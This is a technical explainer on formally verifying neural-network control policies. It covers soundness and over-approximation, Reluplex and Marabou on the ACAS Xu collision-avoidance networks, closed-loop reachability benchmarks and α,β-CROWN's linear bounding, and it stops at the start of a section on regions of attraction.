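# Open-source tools for formally verifying learned control policies

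## What it means to verify a learned control policy

A learned control policy is a function, usually a neural network, trained to map the observed state of a system to a control action. Engineers call the controlled system the plant, which may be a car, an aircraft or a patient on a drip. In *LeLaR* (2025), the plant is a small satellite, InnoCube, and the policy that turns it in orbit was trained entirely in simulation. Formally verifying such a policy means proving that it satisfies a stated property in every case the property covers, or finding a case in which it fails. University groups write much of the verification software and publish the source code, and two yearly competitions compare many of the tools on shared problems.

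The policy and the plant it controls form a closed loop. The policy reads the state and picks an action, the action moves the plant to a new state, and the policy reads the new state. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) write this as xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, π(xₜ)) in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, where x is the state, π the policy and f the plant.

### A loop small enough to check by hand

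Let the state x be a single number that starts somewhere in [-1, 1], with zero as the target. The policy is a network of two ReLU units. ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, leaves a positive number alone and replaces a negative one with zero: ReLU(z) = max(z, 0). The policy computes

u = -ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x),

and the plant then moves to x + 0.5u.

If x is zero or positive, then ReLU(x) = x and ReLU(-x) = 0, so u = -x. If x is negative, then ReLU(x) = 0 and ReLU(-x) = -x, so again u = -x. In both cases the next state is x - 0.5x = 0.5x. As x ranges over [-1, 1], the next state takes exactly the values in [-0.5, 0.5]. The verification is complete because these two cases cover all of the infinitely many starting states.

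Simulation could not have established the same conclusion. Suppose training had left a fault in the policy on an interval of states one millionth wide, which three more ReLU units with large weights could produce. One-step tests from a million random states in [-1, 1] would miss that interval about six times in ten. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, notes that falsification, the deliberate search for failing cases, is good at finding bugs but cannot guarantee that none exist when it finds none. Samples can support a proof only with additional information, such as a guaranteed limit on how fast the behaviour changes between sampled states.

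Even a failure seen in simulation may need checking, because a simulator approximates the plant's continuous motion with numerical steps. The team behind CORA, a reachability tool from the Technical University of Munich, first simulates random runs. If a run violates the specification, the team analyses it again with guaranteed bounds because "simulations are not sound", as they write in the *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026), which gives the results of the yearly competition for closed-loop tools.

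### Three verdicts, and what stands behind them

A verifier can return "verified" if it proved the property for all covered cases, "falsified" if it found a counterexample (an input or starting state for which the property fails), or "unknown" if it did neither. A tool is sound if it never returns "verified" when the property is false, and complete if, given enough time, it always returns "verified" or "falsified". Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a program that always returns "unknown" is sound. Staying sound while deciding most questions within the time limit is hard. Network verification is NP-complete, so no known method runs in a modest amount of time on every network.

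Most tools gain speed by over-approximating, which means they compute a set that certainly contains every true value and may contain others. Suppose a tool analyzes the small example loop by tracking only a lower and an upper limit for each quantity. With x in [-1, 1], both ReLU(x) and ReLU(-x) lie in [0, 1]. The tool does not account for the fact that they can never both be positive, so it puts u in [-1, 1] and the next state in [-1.5, 1.5]. This range is correct but three times as wide as the true range. If the property is "the next state stays within [-1, 1]", the tool must return "unknown" although the property is true. *FAME* (2026), a paper on provable explanations of network decisions, also attributes such "don't know" answers to bounds that are too loose to prove something that holds.

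The usual remedy is branch and bound, which cuts the input region into pieces and bounds each piece separately. Here one cut at zero gives bounds of [-0.5, 1] and [-1, 0.5] for the two halves, which proves the property.

An approximation from the inside has no such safety, because the true range may be wider. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition for network verifiers, samples a network's outputs, improves the extremes with an optimizer, and reports that a property holds if the range it found excludes a violation. The tool's own description in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) calls these results "high-confidence but unsound". The competition awards 10 points for a correct answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one.

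### Four kinds of question

**The network alone.** Open-loop verification checks the network without the plant. For example, one could check whether the hand-sized policy, u = -x, outputs an action of -0.5 or lower for every x between 0.5 and 1, which it does. Tools can handle larger networks in this kind of verification than in any other.

A network verifier alone cannot show that a system stays safe over time, as *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery controller, points out. For example, the policy u = -x pushes toward zero from every state, and any check of the network alone gives the same result however strong the plant's actuator is. But if a stronger actuator makes the next state x + 2.5u, which equals -1.5x, the system swings further from zero with each step. The verifier can still be used if someone first proves, by other means, that any controller whose actions stay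 inside a certain envelope keeps the plant safe. The verifier then only has to show that the network's actions stay inside that envelope. *Vancomycert* describes earlier work that did this for airborne collision avoidance.

One form of verification checks the **closed loop over a limited time**. In the ARCH-COMP report's cruise-control benchmark, two cars drive one behind the other at a safe distance, and the lead car suddenly slows. A network with five layers of 20 neurons sets the rear car's acceleration ten times a second. The task is to verify whether the rear car keeps a safe distance for the next 5 seconds.

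*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) gives the general form of such a question. It specifies the policy, the plant's equations, a set of starting states, a set of possible disturbances, a time step, a number of steps, a goal set and, for each step, a set of unsafe states. The system passes if every trajectory enters the goal set at some step and never enters an unsafe state. Many benchmarks require only one of these two conditions.

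Reachability tools compute, step by step, an over-approximation of the reachable set, which is the set of all states the loop can be in at a given time. Each step starts from the widened result of the last, so the excess compounds. In the small example loop, the true reachable set halves at every step and is about [-0.03, 0.03] after five steps. The crude limits used above grow by half at every step and reach about [-7.6, 7.6] after five. Much of the engineering in reachability tools goes into slowing this growth. *Vancomycert* gives this growth as the reason such tools stop at a finite horizon.

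Proving a property for all future time, rather than up to a fixed horizon, requires a different kind of argument. It usually relies on a certificate function, a function of the state whose properties imply stability or safety. The classic example is the Lyapunov function, an energy-like function that is zero at the target, positive everywhere else, and smaller after every step. For the small example loop, V(x) = x² works. The next state is 0.5x, so V drops to a quarter of its value. The next state is also still inside [-1, 1], so the same one-step inequality holds at every later step. After t steps V is at most 0.25 to the power t, so the state settles toward zero from every allowed start.

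A barrier function is used in a similar way to prove safety. It marks off a region of states, and its conditions ensure that the loop never leaves that region. Both methods require someone to find a suitable function. If a candidate fails the check, the policy may still be stable, because the fault may lie in the candidate.

When the plant behaves randomly, a policy may fail by chance, so verification computes how likely it is to succeed. A Markov decision process (MDP) models such a plant by listing the probabilities of the next states for each state and action. Gross (2026), in *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC*, examines how likely a patient is to survive under a trained treatment policy, and illustrates the modelling language with a four-state example. From the initial state, one treatment leads to survival with probability 0.3 and to an intermediate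 state with probability 0.7. From there, the same treatment leads to survival with probability 0.8 and to death with probability 0.2. A policy that always chooses this treatment fixes every transition probability, so the MDP becomes a Markov chain, and the survival probability is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.86. If the policy instead starts with the other treatment, which leads to the intermediate state with probability 0.4 and otherwise to death, the survival probability is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32.

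Simulating patients would estimate these figures with a sampling error. According to *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking* (2026), the model checker Storm instead computes the probability on the whole chain, up to a small numerical error.

### What every proof takes as given

Verifying a learned control policy gives a conditional guarantee. The guarantee holds if the plant behaves like its model, the system starts in the stated set of initial states, the specification expresses what people wanted, and the computer running the policy does the arithmetic assumed in the proof.

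The plant model is usually the weakest of these assumptions. The cruise-control equations describe each car by position, speed and acceleration, with one fixed coefficient for air drag, and leave out hills, wet roads and worn brakes. The gap between simulation and the real plant is a familiar problem for policies trained in simulation, and *LeLaR* describes it as a significant challenge for its satellite. A proof based on the plant model has the same gap. Adding a bounded disturbance to the equations weakens the assumption, since the proof then covers every disturbance within the bound, but the bound is also an assumption. According to Manganaris and colleagues, the methods that carry sets of states through a loop depend on highly accurate, deterministic models, and researchers have mostly demonstrated them in small simulated domains.

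Starting sets can be narrow. In the cruise-control benchmark, the following car starts at a speed between 30 and 30.2 and the lead car at a speed between 32 and 32.2. A proof for that set covers infinitely many situations, but it does not cover one in which either car starts at 31.

The specification needs equally close reading. Sasaki and colleagues introduce the cruise-control question as whether the cars collide, but the formal condition is stricter. The gap must never fall below 10 plus 1.4 times the speed of the car behind, which is 52 at a speed of 30. A "falsified" result on this benchmark would therefore mean that the car behind came closer than the rule allows, perhaps without nearly colliding. The proof also assumes that the lead car slows in one prescribed way, so it would not apply if that car braked harder.

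The easiest assumption to overlook is exact arithmetic. Most proofs concern a network that computes with real numbers, while the deployed network rounds. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) show that 2²⁴ + 1 - 2²⁴ evaluates to 0 in single precision and 1 in double precision. The order of additions can also change a result, and parallel hardware may not keep that order fixed. Szász and colleagues therefore distinguish theoretical soundness, a correct bound on the exact network, from practical soundness, a correct bound on the deployed network's output. They prove that a tool can be theoretically sound without being practically sound.

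### What a verification library consists of

The tools differ considerably in their internals, but most share a few parts. One is a model reader, which loads the policy. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes a reader that converts a network in ONNX, a common file format for trained networks, into linear equations and ReLU conditions. α,β-CROWN, the verifier that Li and colleagues present, accepts any computation built from operations it supports, so a user can give it the plant, the policy and a Lyapunov function combined into one formula.

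A specification reader loads the property, often from a file in the VNN-LIB format. The file follows the convention of the neural network verification competition and describes a counterexample rather than the desired behaviour. For the small example loop, it would specify an x in [-1, 1] whose next state is above 0.5 or below -0.5. No such x exists, so the tool returns "unsatisfiable", which means the property holds.

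One part of the verifier searches for a counterexample, often by projected gradient descent. This method starts from many candidate inputs, moves each in the direction that most reduces the margin by which the property holds, and pushes it back whenever it leaves the allowed region. The other part, the bounding engine, tries to prove the property by computing guaranteed limits on the outputs and, where those are too loose, splitting the problem. α,β-CROWN starts with the steps that take the least computation. It searches for a counterexample, then makes one quick pass of bounds, and starts splitting the problem, using branch and bound, only if neither step settles the question. SuperSimple, which Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University wrote as a teaching tool and a baseline for the 2026 competition, leaves out the splitting and returns "unknown" when the bounds are too loose to settle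 the question.

Closed-loop tools also need an engine for the plant. CROWN-Reach, for example, bounds the network with the same technique as α,β-CROWN and follows the plant's continuous motion with Taylor models, which are polynomials with a guaranteed error margin. COOL-MC, the tool Gross uses, lists the states that the policy can reach and passes the resulting chain to Storm, so it doesn't need to compute bounds.

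In the last step, the tool reports its verdict, with a counterexample if there is one, or the bounds or probability it computed. Anyone can check a claimed counterexample by running the network on it and looking at the output, as the competition's organizers do. A "verified" verdict is harder to check because it comes with no such input to run, so for some queries Marabou can also write out a proof record that a separate, simpler program can check step by step.

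## Marabou and aircraft collision avoidance: checking the network alone

Marabou is an open-source network verifier developed mainly at Stanford University and the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes its predecessor and tests it on the networks of an early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Those networks became the field's first standard test, and the yearly competition for network verifiers still used them in 2026.

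### Forty-five networks in place of a table

The developers of ACAS Xu first computed its turn advisories offline and stored them in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. Because certified avionics hardware might not have enough memory for the table, engineers trained a neural network to reproduce it. They later replaced that network with 45 smaller ones, which answer faster and together take up less than 3 megabytes.

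Seven quantities describe an encounter between the aircraft that carries the system, called the ownship, and another aircraft, the intruder:

- ρ, the distance between them in feet
- θ, the direction of the intruder as seen from the ownship's heading, in radians
- ψ, the intruder's heading relative to the ownship's, in radians
- v_own and v_int, the two speeds in feet per second
- τ, the time in seconds until the aircraft lose vertical separation
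- the previous advisory

The engineers picked nine values of τ and trained one network for each combination of τ value and previous advisory, of which there are five. Each network takes the remaining five quantities as inputs, has six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs, and outputs a score for each possible advisory. The advisories are "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score.

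Engineers had tested ACAS Xu in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but this left the inputs between the samples unchecked. Existing verifiers could handle only about 10 to 20 hidden units, while an ACAS Xu network has 300. The network has only five inputs, however, and verifying it mattered in practice.

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties for these networks. The third covers an intruder that is straight ahead and flying toward the ownship, and requires that the network not answer "clear of conflict":

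if 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, -0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980 and v_int ≥ 960,
then the score for "clear of conflict" is not the lowest.

Reluplex proved this for all 42 networks on which the team tested it. The eighth property concerns a single network, the one for τ = 100 and a previous advisory of "weak left". With so much time left, the network should either continue the weak left turn or clear the conflict:

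if 0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60760, -π ≤ θ ≤ -0.75π, -0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1, and both speeds lie between 600 and 1200,
then the lowest score belongs to "weak left" or "clear of conflict".

Reluplex found a counterexample after about 11 hours. The counterexample confirmed a mismatch, already seen in simulations, between the network and the lookup table. The team expected retraining to fix it.

A counterexample can reveal a fault in the property rather than in the network. The second property states that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst score when the intruder is far away and much slower. This property failed on 35 of 36 networks, but the team later decided that the behaviour was acceptable because the networks have a strong bias toward repeating their previous advisory.

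### How Reluplex decides a property

Reluplex searches for an input that violates the property. The small example loop can show how. Its policy is u = -ReLU(x) + ReLU(-x), its next state is x + 0.5u, and x starts in [-1, 1]. Suppose the property is "the next state stays below 0.6". With b for the input of each ReLU and f for its output, a violation has to satisfy all of these conditions:

b₁ = x and b₂ = -x
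u = -f₁ + f₂
-1 ≤ x ≤ 1
x + 0.5u ≥ 0.6
f₁ = ReLU(b₁) and f₂ = ReLU(b₂)

Everything except the last line is linear. The simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear problems, either finds values that satisfy a set of linear conditions or shows that none exist. It cannot handle the ReLUs directly, but each ReLU is linear within each of its two phases, active (b is at least 0 and f = b) and inactive (b is at most 0 and f = 0). Simplex could therefore be run once for every combination of phases, but 300 ReLUs have 2³⁰⁰ combinations, which is too many to check.

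Reluplex instead delays choosing phases as long as possible. It first lets simplex treat f₁ and f₂ as free nonnegative variables. Simplex might return x = 1 with f₁ = f₂ = 0, which gives a next state of 1. The linear conditions hold, but f₁ should be 1. Reluplex corrects f₁, and the next state drops to 0.5, which is too low. Simplex can raise it back up to 0.6 by setting f₂ to 0.2, but b₂ is -1, so f₂ has to be 0. Correcting f₂ returns the next state to 0.5, and the search begins to repeat the same steps.

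After five corrections to the same ReLU, Reluplex splits the problem on that ReLU's phase:

- **First ReLU active.** Now x lies in [0, 1] and f₁ = x. Since b₂ = -x cannot be positive, the second ReLU must be inactive and f₂ = 0. The next state is 0.5x, at most 0.5, which contradicts the condition that it be at least 0.6.
- **First ReLU inactive.** Now x lies in [-1, 0] and f₁ = 0. Since b₂ = -x cannot be negative, the second ReLU must be active and f₂ = -x. The next state is again 0.5x, at most 0, which is another contradiction.

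Neither branch has a solution, so no violation exists and the property is verified. One split was enough for two ReLUs because the bounds on x determined whether the second was active.

Some queries need no split. If the property were "the next state stays below 0.4", the first correction would give x = 1, f₁ = 1, f₂ = 0 and a next state of 0.5. These values satisfy every condition, so x = 1 would be a counterexample.

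On the ACAS Xu networks, Katz and colleagues often found that splitting on about a tenth of the ReLUs fixed the phases of all the others. Reluplex also traces a contradiction back to the split that caused it and undoes every later split at once. Checking the third property on its 42 networks took 52,080 splits and just under eight hours.

General-purpose solvers did much worse. The team gave five of them eight simpler queries, with a limit of four hours each. CVC4 and Z3 solved none, Yices and MathSat solved two each, and Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, each in 93 seconds or less. It still ran out of time on the seventh property, which rules out strong turns when vertical separation is large and covers almost the whole input range.

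### Marabou's interface and present state

Marabou began as a rewrite of Reluplex. Version 2.0 still combines simplex with case splitting, but Wu and colleagues replaced the one-at-a-time corrections with a procedure called DeepSoI. It adds up a candidate's violations of the ReLU conditions and tries to reduce the total to zero, partly through random moves. If the total reaches zero, the candidate is a counterexample. If the search stalls, Marabou splits on the ReLU with the largest estimated effect on the total. It also recomputes the bounds of the whole network after every split, which often fixes the phases of more ReLUs.

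Most users would work with Marabou through Python. One call loads a network from an ONNX file, a line such as `Var(X[0]) >= 0.5` limits an input, a similar line describes the forbidden output, and a final call starts the solver. Marabou also runs from the command line and reads VNN-LIB files. It is free under a modified BSD licence and installs with pip on Linux and macOS.

Marabou's Python interface accepts conditions that link several networks, so one query can cover several runs of a policy. A user can load k copies of the policy and add conditions that make each later copy's input the state produced by the previous copy's action. Wu and colleagues report that one group used this to look for infinite loops in a robot's navigation policy, by asking whether the state after k steps could equal the starting state. Marabou found loops in cases where gradient-based searches found none, and some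 of the loops also occurred on the real robot. The approach is limited because each extra step adds another full set of ReLUs, and the robot's motion has to fit the kinds of constraint Marabou supports.

Marabou came second in the 2023 competition and scored highest among the tools that ran only on ordinary processors. It is not among the entrants listed in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025), or among the 13 that Ladner and colleagues list for 2026. Ten of those 13 ran on machines with a graphics processor, which Marabou does not use.

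Marabou is still being developed. In *Learning Lookahead Lemmas for Neural Network Verification*, Davis and Wu (2026) ran the current version on 163 ACAS Xu queries, allowing 20 minutes and four processor cores for each. It proved 99 properties, refuted 24 and ran out of time on 40. In 2017, Reluplex needed an average of more than two and a half hours per network to prove the first of the ten properties.

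Davis and Wu then added a step before the search that tries each undecided ReLU in both phases and records what each phase implies. In the small example loop, it would record that the second ReLU is inactive whenever the first is active. During the search, Marabou can discard any branch that contradicts these records without computing new bounds. With this addition, it proved 124 properties, refuted the same 24 and ran out of time on only 15. Refutations took 115 seconds on average instead of 53. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses similar trial runs to choose which ReLU to split on next.

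### What NP-completeness implies

Katz and colleagues also proved that deciding such queries is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems for which a computer can quickly confirm a "yes" answer given the right evidence. Here the question is whether a violation exists, and the evidence is a counterexample.

To show that the problem is as hard as any in NP, the team translated the logic problem 3-SAT into a network. 3-SAT asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, where each clause joins three variables or their negations with "or". With 1 for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU can evaluate a clause:

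y = 1 - ReLU(1 - q₁ - q₂ - q₃)

The value of y is 1 if at least one q is 1, and 0 if all three are 0. A negated variable enters as 1 - x. The output layer adds up the clause values, and the query is whether the sum can equal the number of clauses. Because a network's inputs can be any real numbers, the full construction has extra ReLUs that force each input close to 0 or 1. A verifier that answered every such query quickly would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every other problem in NP.

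A method that is fast on all networks can thus exist only if P = NP, which remains an open question. Even if P and NP differ, NP-completeness alone does not show that verification time must grow exponentially with network size. The worst-case time could grow faster than any fixed power of the size but more slowly than an exponential.

NP-completeness also concerns only the worst case. On the ACAS Xu properties, Reluplex split on far fewer than all 300 ReLUs. People find out how long a particular network takes to verify by trying it.

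### From the network to the encounter

The third ACAS Xu property provides little protection against collisions. It covers aircraft that are at most 1,800 feet apart and approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the ownship only about 20 feet sideways. Whether the aircraft miss each other depends on the advisories of the previous minute and how the ownship responded to them, and the property covers neither.

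Bak and Tran (2022) checked the full loop in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They added a step that rounds the state to a grid before the network runs. Every state in a grid cell then gets the same advisory, so it is enough to run the network once per cell, and the method doesn't require analyzing the ReLUs. Rounding in effect turns the networks back into a very large table, but the table doesn't have to be stored.

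The search runs backward from the unsafe states, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart horizontally and have no vertical separation. With cells of 500 feet, 100 feet per second and 1.5 degrees, the unsafe states form 1,267,200 pieces. For each piece, the program assumes that a certain advisory was in force during the last second and computes exactly which states could have led there. It keeps only the cells in which the network would have issued that advisory, and steps back another second. If no cells remain, the piece is unreachable. If the search reaches a state in which the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, beyond the range of the system, it has found a complete path from a normal start to a near collision.

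A path that leads to a collision in the rounded system may not do so in the original system, so Bak and Tran replayed it on the original networks. If the original system avoided the collision, they made the grid finer and searched again.

The analysis assumed perfect sensors, a pilot who obeys at once, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed, all of which favor the system. Even so, the search usually took less than a minute to find a near collision that also occurred with the original networks. In one case, a fast intruder came into range and the system ordered a turn immediately, but the ownship was too slow to get clear. In another, more worrying case, the intruder was approaching from behind and the ownship was already moving away from its path when the system turned the ownship back into it. A third near collision followed a sudden switch from a weak left to a strong right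 turn when the angle θ jumped from -π to π. The two values describe the same direction, but the network receives them as opposite ends of its input range.

Bak and Tran could prove the rounded system safe when they limited the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took about 32 minutes. It does not extend to the original networks, and it checks for collisions only once a second. For speeds between 950 and 1,000 feet per second, they found a near collision at 964.1 when using the original networks.

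Random simulation would probably have missed that case. The pair ran 150 million random encounters in which the aircraft started at different heights, and only about seven ended in a near collision. The ownship was never faster than 343 feet per second in those near collisions. When both aircraft were at the same height, simulation found near collisions more often, at about 17 per 1.5 million encounters, and nearly all involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder.

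These results show that networks can satisfy sensible input-output properties, as these did in 2017, and still steer an aircraft into a near collision. The results concern an early prototype, so they are not evidence about any system in service.

### VerticalCAS: the same networks, different verdicts

The 2026 competition for closed-loop tools includes a smaller relative of ACAS Xu called VerticalCAS, which advises a pilot to climb or descend. It has nine networks, one for each possible previous advisory. Each has three inputs (relative height, the ownship's climb rate and the time until the aircraft lose horizontal separation), five hidden layers of 20 ReLUs, and nine outputs.

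The ownship starts 129 to 133 feet above the intruder and descends toward it, with 25 seconds until they lose horizontal separation. Once a second, a network issues an advisory and the pilot picks an acceleration from a short list. After an advisory to climb, for instance, the pilot may accelerate upward at g/4, 7g/24 or g/3, where g is the acceleration of gravity. The height difference must exceed 100 feet at the end of each of the first ten seconds.

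The specification asks for this under every choice the pilot could make. Because some tools cannot handle all the choices efficiently, Sasaki and colleagues also allow two fixed pilots, one who always takes the middle acceleration and one who always takes the acceleration that brings the ownship closest to the intruder. CORA and CROWN-Reach checked both and agreed on every verdict:

| Initial descent (feet per second) | Middle response | Worst response |
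|---|---|---|
| 19.5 | verified | verified |
| 22.5 | verified | falsified |
| 25.5 | falsified | falsified |
| 28.5 | falsified | falsified |

A third tool, JuliaReach, checked only the middle response and reached the same verdicts.

The benchmark's equations of motion explain the row for 22.5. Suppose the ownship starts 129 feet above the intruder and the system advises a climb from the first second. With the middle pilot acceleration, the height difference is 111.2 feet after one second, 102.8 after two and 103.8 after three, and then keeps growing. With the weakest, which is only 1.3 feet per second squared less, the difference is 110.5, 100.1 and then 97.7 feet, which violates the specification.

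No collision-avoidance network could pass the tests in the last two rows. An ownship that starts 129 feet above the intruder and descends at 25.5 feet per second is only 99.5 feet above it two seconds later, even if the pilot pulls up from the first second at g/3, the strongest response the benchmark allows. At 28.5 feet per second, the ownship ends up too close from every starting height in the set.

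A "falsified" verdict here does not mean that the aircraft nearly collided, because the formal condition covers only vertical separation. A near mid-air collision requires separation of less than 100 feet vertically and less than 500 feet horizontally, and after ten seconds the aircraft are still 15 seconds from losing horizontal separation.

The "verified" entries are also narrow. Even at 19.5 feet per second, they hold only for two pilots with fixed responses, not for every pilot the specification allows. A pilot who responds strongly in one second and weakly in the next could cause a different sequence of advisories, which these results don't cover.

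## α,β-CROWN: proving stability and safety by bounding formulas

The near collisions that Bak and Tran found arose in the closed loop. To prove properties of that loop, a verifier has to handle the plant's equations as well as the network, and those equations often contain products, sines and square roots. α,β-CROWN (alpha-beta-CROWN) bounds these operations the same way it bounds a network. A team led by Huan Zhang at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign develops the tool, which won the competition for network verifiers in 2025 and 2026. Its name combines CROWN, a 2018 method for bounding networks, with α and β, two sets of adjustable numbers that later versions added. The bounding engine is also available as a separate open-source library, auto_LiRPA.

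### One formula for policy, plant and certificate

α,β-CROWN answers one basic question: is F(x) > 0 for every x in a box B? A box gives each input a lower and an upper limit. F can be any formula that breaks down into a chain of simple operations, each passing its result to the next. Programmers call such a chain a computation graph. A neural network is one, and so are the equations of a plant and a Lyapunov function V.

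Joining these graphs produces a larger one. The state x goes into the policy π, and x and the chosen action go into the plant f. The resulting next state goes into V, while a second copy of V takes x directly. One subtraction at the end gives

F(x) = V(x) - V(f(x, π(x))).

If F is positive at a state, V decreases in the next step from that state. For the small example loop, where the next state is 0.5x, V(x) = x² gives F(x) = x² - 0.25x² = 0.75x². This is positive everywhere except at the target, where it is zero. That zero causes a practical problem, discussed below.

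The bounding procedure treats the learned parts of the graph and the parts that encode physics the same way. Li and colleagues point out that switching from one property to another therefore usually means changing only a few lines of the user's code.

### Bounding with straight lines

Tracking only a lower and an upper limit for each quantity, a method called interval arithmetic, put the next state of the small example loop in [-1.5, 1.5]. α,β-CROWN carries straight lines through the graph instead. It looks for coefficients a and b such that

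F(x) ≥ a·x + b for every x in the box.

The minimum of the right-hand side is easy to compute by setting each input to its lower limit if its coefficient is positive and to its upper limit if the coefficient is negative. If the minimum is above zero, the property holds on the whole box.

Additions and multiplications by constants are already linear. Every other operation needs one line that stays below it and one that stays above it. For a ReLU whose input z lies between l and h, there are three cases:

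- If h ≤ 0, then ReLU(z) = 0.
- If l ≥ 0, then ReLU(z) = z.
- If l < 0 < h, then αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z - l)/(h - l), for any α between 0 and 1.

In the third case, the upper line connects the two ends of the ReLU's graph, and the lower line passes through the origin with slope α. Other operations have different bounding lines, such as suitable tangents and chords for a sine. For a product xy with x ≥ p and y ≥ q, we have (x - p)(y - q) ≥ 0, which gives the lower bound xy ≥ qx + py - pq.

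The tool starts at the output and works backward, replacing one operation at a time with its line until only the input x is left. The sign of each coefficient determines which line to use. In the small example loop,

next state = x - 0.5 ReLU(x) + 0.5 ReLU(-x).

Both ReLUs have inputs in [-1, 1], so the upper lines are 0.5x + 0.5 for ReLU(x) and -0.5x + 0.5 for ReLU(-x). To find an upper limit on the next state, the tool needs the lower line for ReLU(x), which has a negative coefficient, and the upper line for ReLU(-x), which has a positive one. With α = 0.5, this gives

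next state ≤ x - 0.5(0.5x) + 0.5(-0.5x + 0.5) = 0.5x + 0.25.

The right-hand side is largest at x = 1, where it equals 0.75. The mirror-image calculation gives a lower limit of -0.75. The range [-0.75, 0.75] is half as wide as the interval arithmetic range, and it proves without splitting that the next state stays within [-1, 1]. A larger x raises the next state directly and lowers it through the action. The linear bound gives a narrower range because it combines both effects in one coefficient, while interval arithmetic bounds them separately.

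Any slope α between 0 and 1 gives a correct upper limit on the next state, 1 - 0.5α. This limit is 1 for α = 0, 0.75 for α = 0.5, and 0.5, the exact value, for α = 1. Because every choice is valid, the tool can adjust the slopes by gradient ascent, much as training adjusts weights, and stop at any time. In a larger network each ReLU has its own slope, and the best values depend on the box and on the property.

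To draw its lines, the tool needs the input range of every ReLU. In the small example loop, these ranges follow directly from the range of x. In a deeper network, the tool finds each one by running the same backward procedure with that ReLU's input treated as the output. One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient during training, and a graphics processor can run it on many boxes at once.

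### Splitting the box

When the bounding lines are too loose, α,β-CROWN uses branch and bound. In the small example loop, with α still at 0.5, splitting once at zero is enough. Both ReLUs have fixed phases within each half, so the lines become exact. The bounds are [0, 0.5] for the right half and [-0.5, 0] for the left, which together give [-0.5, 0.5].

The tool splits the box last, after the gradient search and the quick bounding pass. It reuses the ReLU ranges from the quick pass and repeats the gradient search inside each piece, because a counterexample can be easier to find in a smaller region.

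The choice of cuts affects the speed considerably. A simple rule is to halve the longest side of the box. Li and colleagues usually multiply each side's length by the size of its coefficient in the linear bound and halve the side with the largest product, since that input has the most influence on the bound. A graphics processor can handle tens of thousands of pieces at a time, but the number of pieces can grow very quickly with the number of state variables. Cutting every side into ten would give 100 pieces for two variables, a million for six and a trillion for twelve. Branch and bound needs far fewer pieces when most of the box is easy to verify, because it only cuts where the bounds are loose.

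A linear bound can be useful even if it fails to prove the property on a whole piece. Suppose we want to prove that the next state of the small example loop stays below 0.6. The bound 0.5x + 0.25 is below 0.6 whenever x is below 0.7, so only the states from 0.7 to 1 still need checking. For those states, the ReLUs are in fixed phases and the next state is at most 0.5. An addition called Clip-and-Verify trims each piece in this way. The α,β-CROWN team told Kaulen and colleagues that Clip-and-Verify can cut the size and running time of Lyapunov problems by more than half.

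Cutting the input box is impractical for a policy that takes in camera images, which have thousands of inputs. For such networks, α,β-CROWN can split on the phase of a ReLU, as Marabou does, and this is where β comes in. Consider the branch of the small example loop in which the first ReLU is active, so x ≥ 0. If the tool keeps the original box and uses α = 0.5 for the other ReLU, the lower bound on the next state is

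x - 0.5x + 0.5(-0.5x) = 0.25x.

On [-1, 1], the bound has a minimum of -0.25 at x = -1, which is outside this branch. Since x is not negative in this branch, subtracting βx for any β ≥ 0 cannot raise the bound, so it is still correct. With β = 0.25, the bound becomes 0 everywhere, which is the exact minimum for the branch. The tool tunes β together with α.

Splitting can fail at the target, where F is zero. Suppose the tool must check that V drops by at least a tenth in each step, so V(next) - 0.9V(x) ≤ 0. For V(x) = x², this holds in the small example loop because the left side equals -0.65x². But on a piece [-w, w] around the target, the best constant lower limit for V(x) is 0, while V(next) can be as high as 0.25w². The computed upper limit on the left side is therefore 0.25w², which is positive however small w is, so the tool could keep splitting forever.

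One solution is to allow a small tolerance. In an example from Li and colleagues, the tool only has to prove that the left side is below 0.000001. With that tolerance, a piece around the target in the small example loop passes once w is below 0.002. The tolerance slightly weakens the guarantee. If V can rise by up to 0.000001 beyond the intended limit in each step, the proof only shows that V eventually settles at or below 0.00001, so x ends up within about 0.003 of the target.

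A different choice of V can avoid the problem. With V(x) = |x| and a cut exactly at zero, V is linear on each side. On [0, w], 0.9V(x) - V(next) is 0.9x - 0.5x = 0.4x, which is never negative, and the linear bound is exact. *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2024) builds some of its Lyapunov functions from absolute values and changes the splitting rule to favour cuts at the target.

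### From a box to a region of attraction

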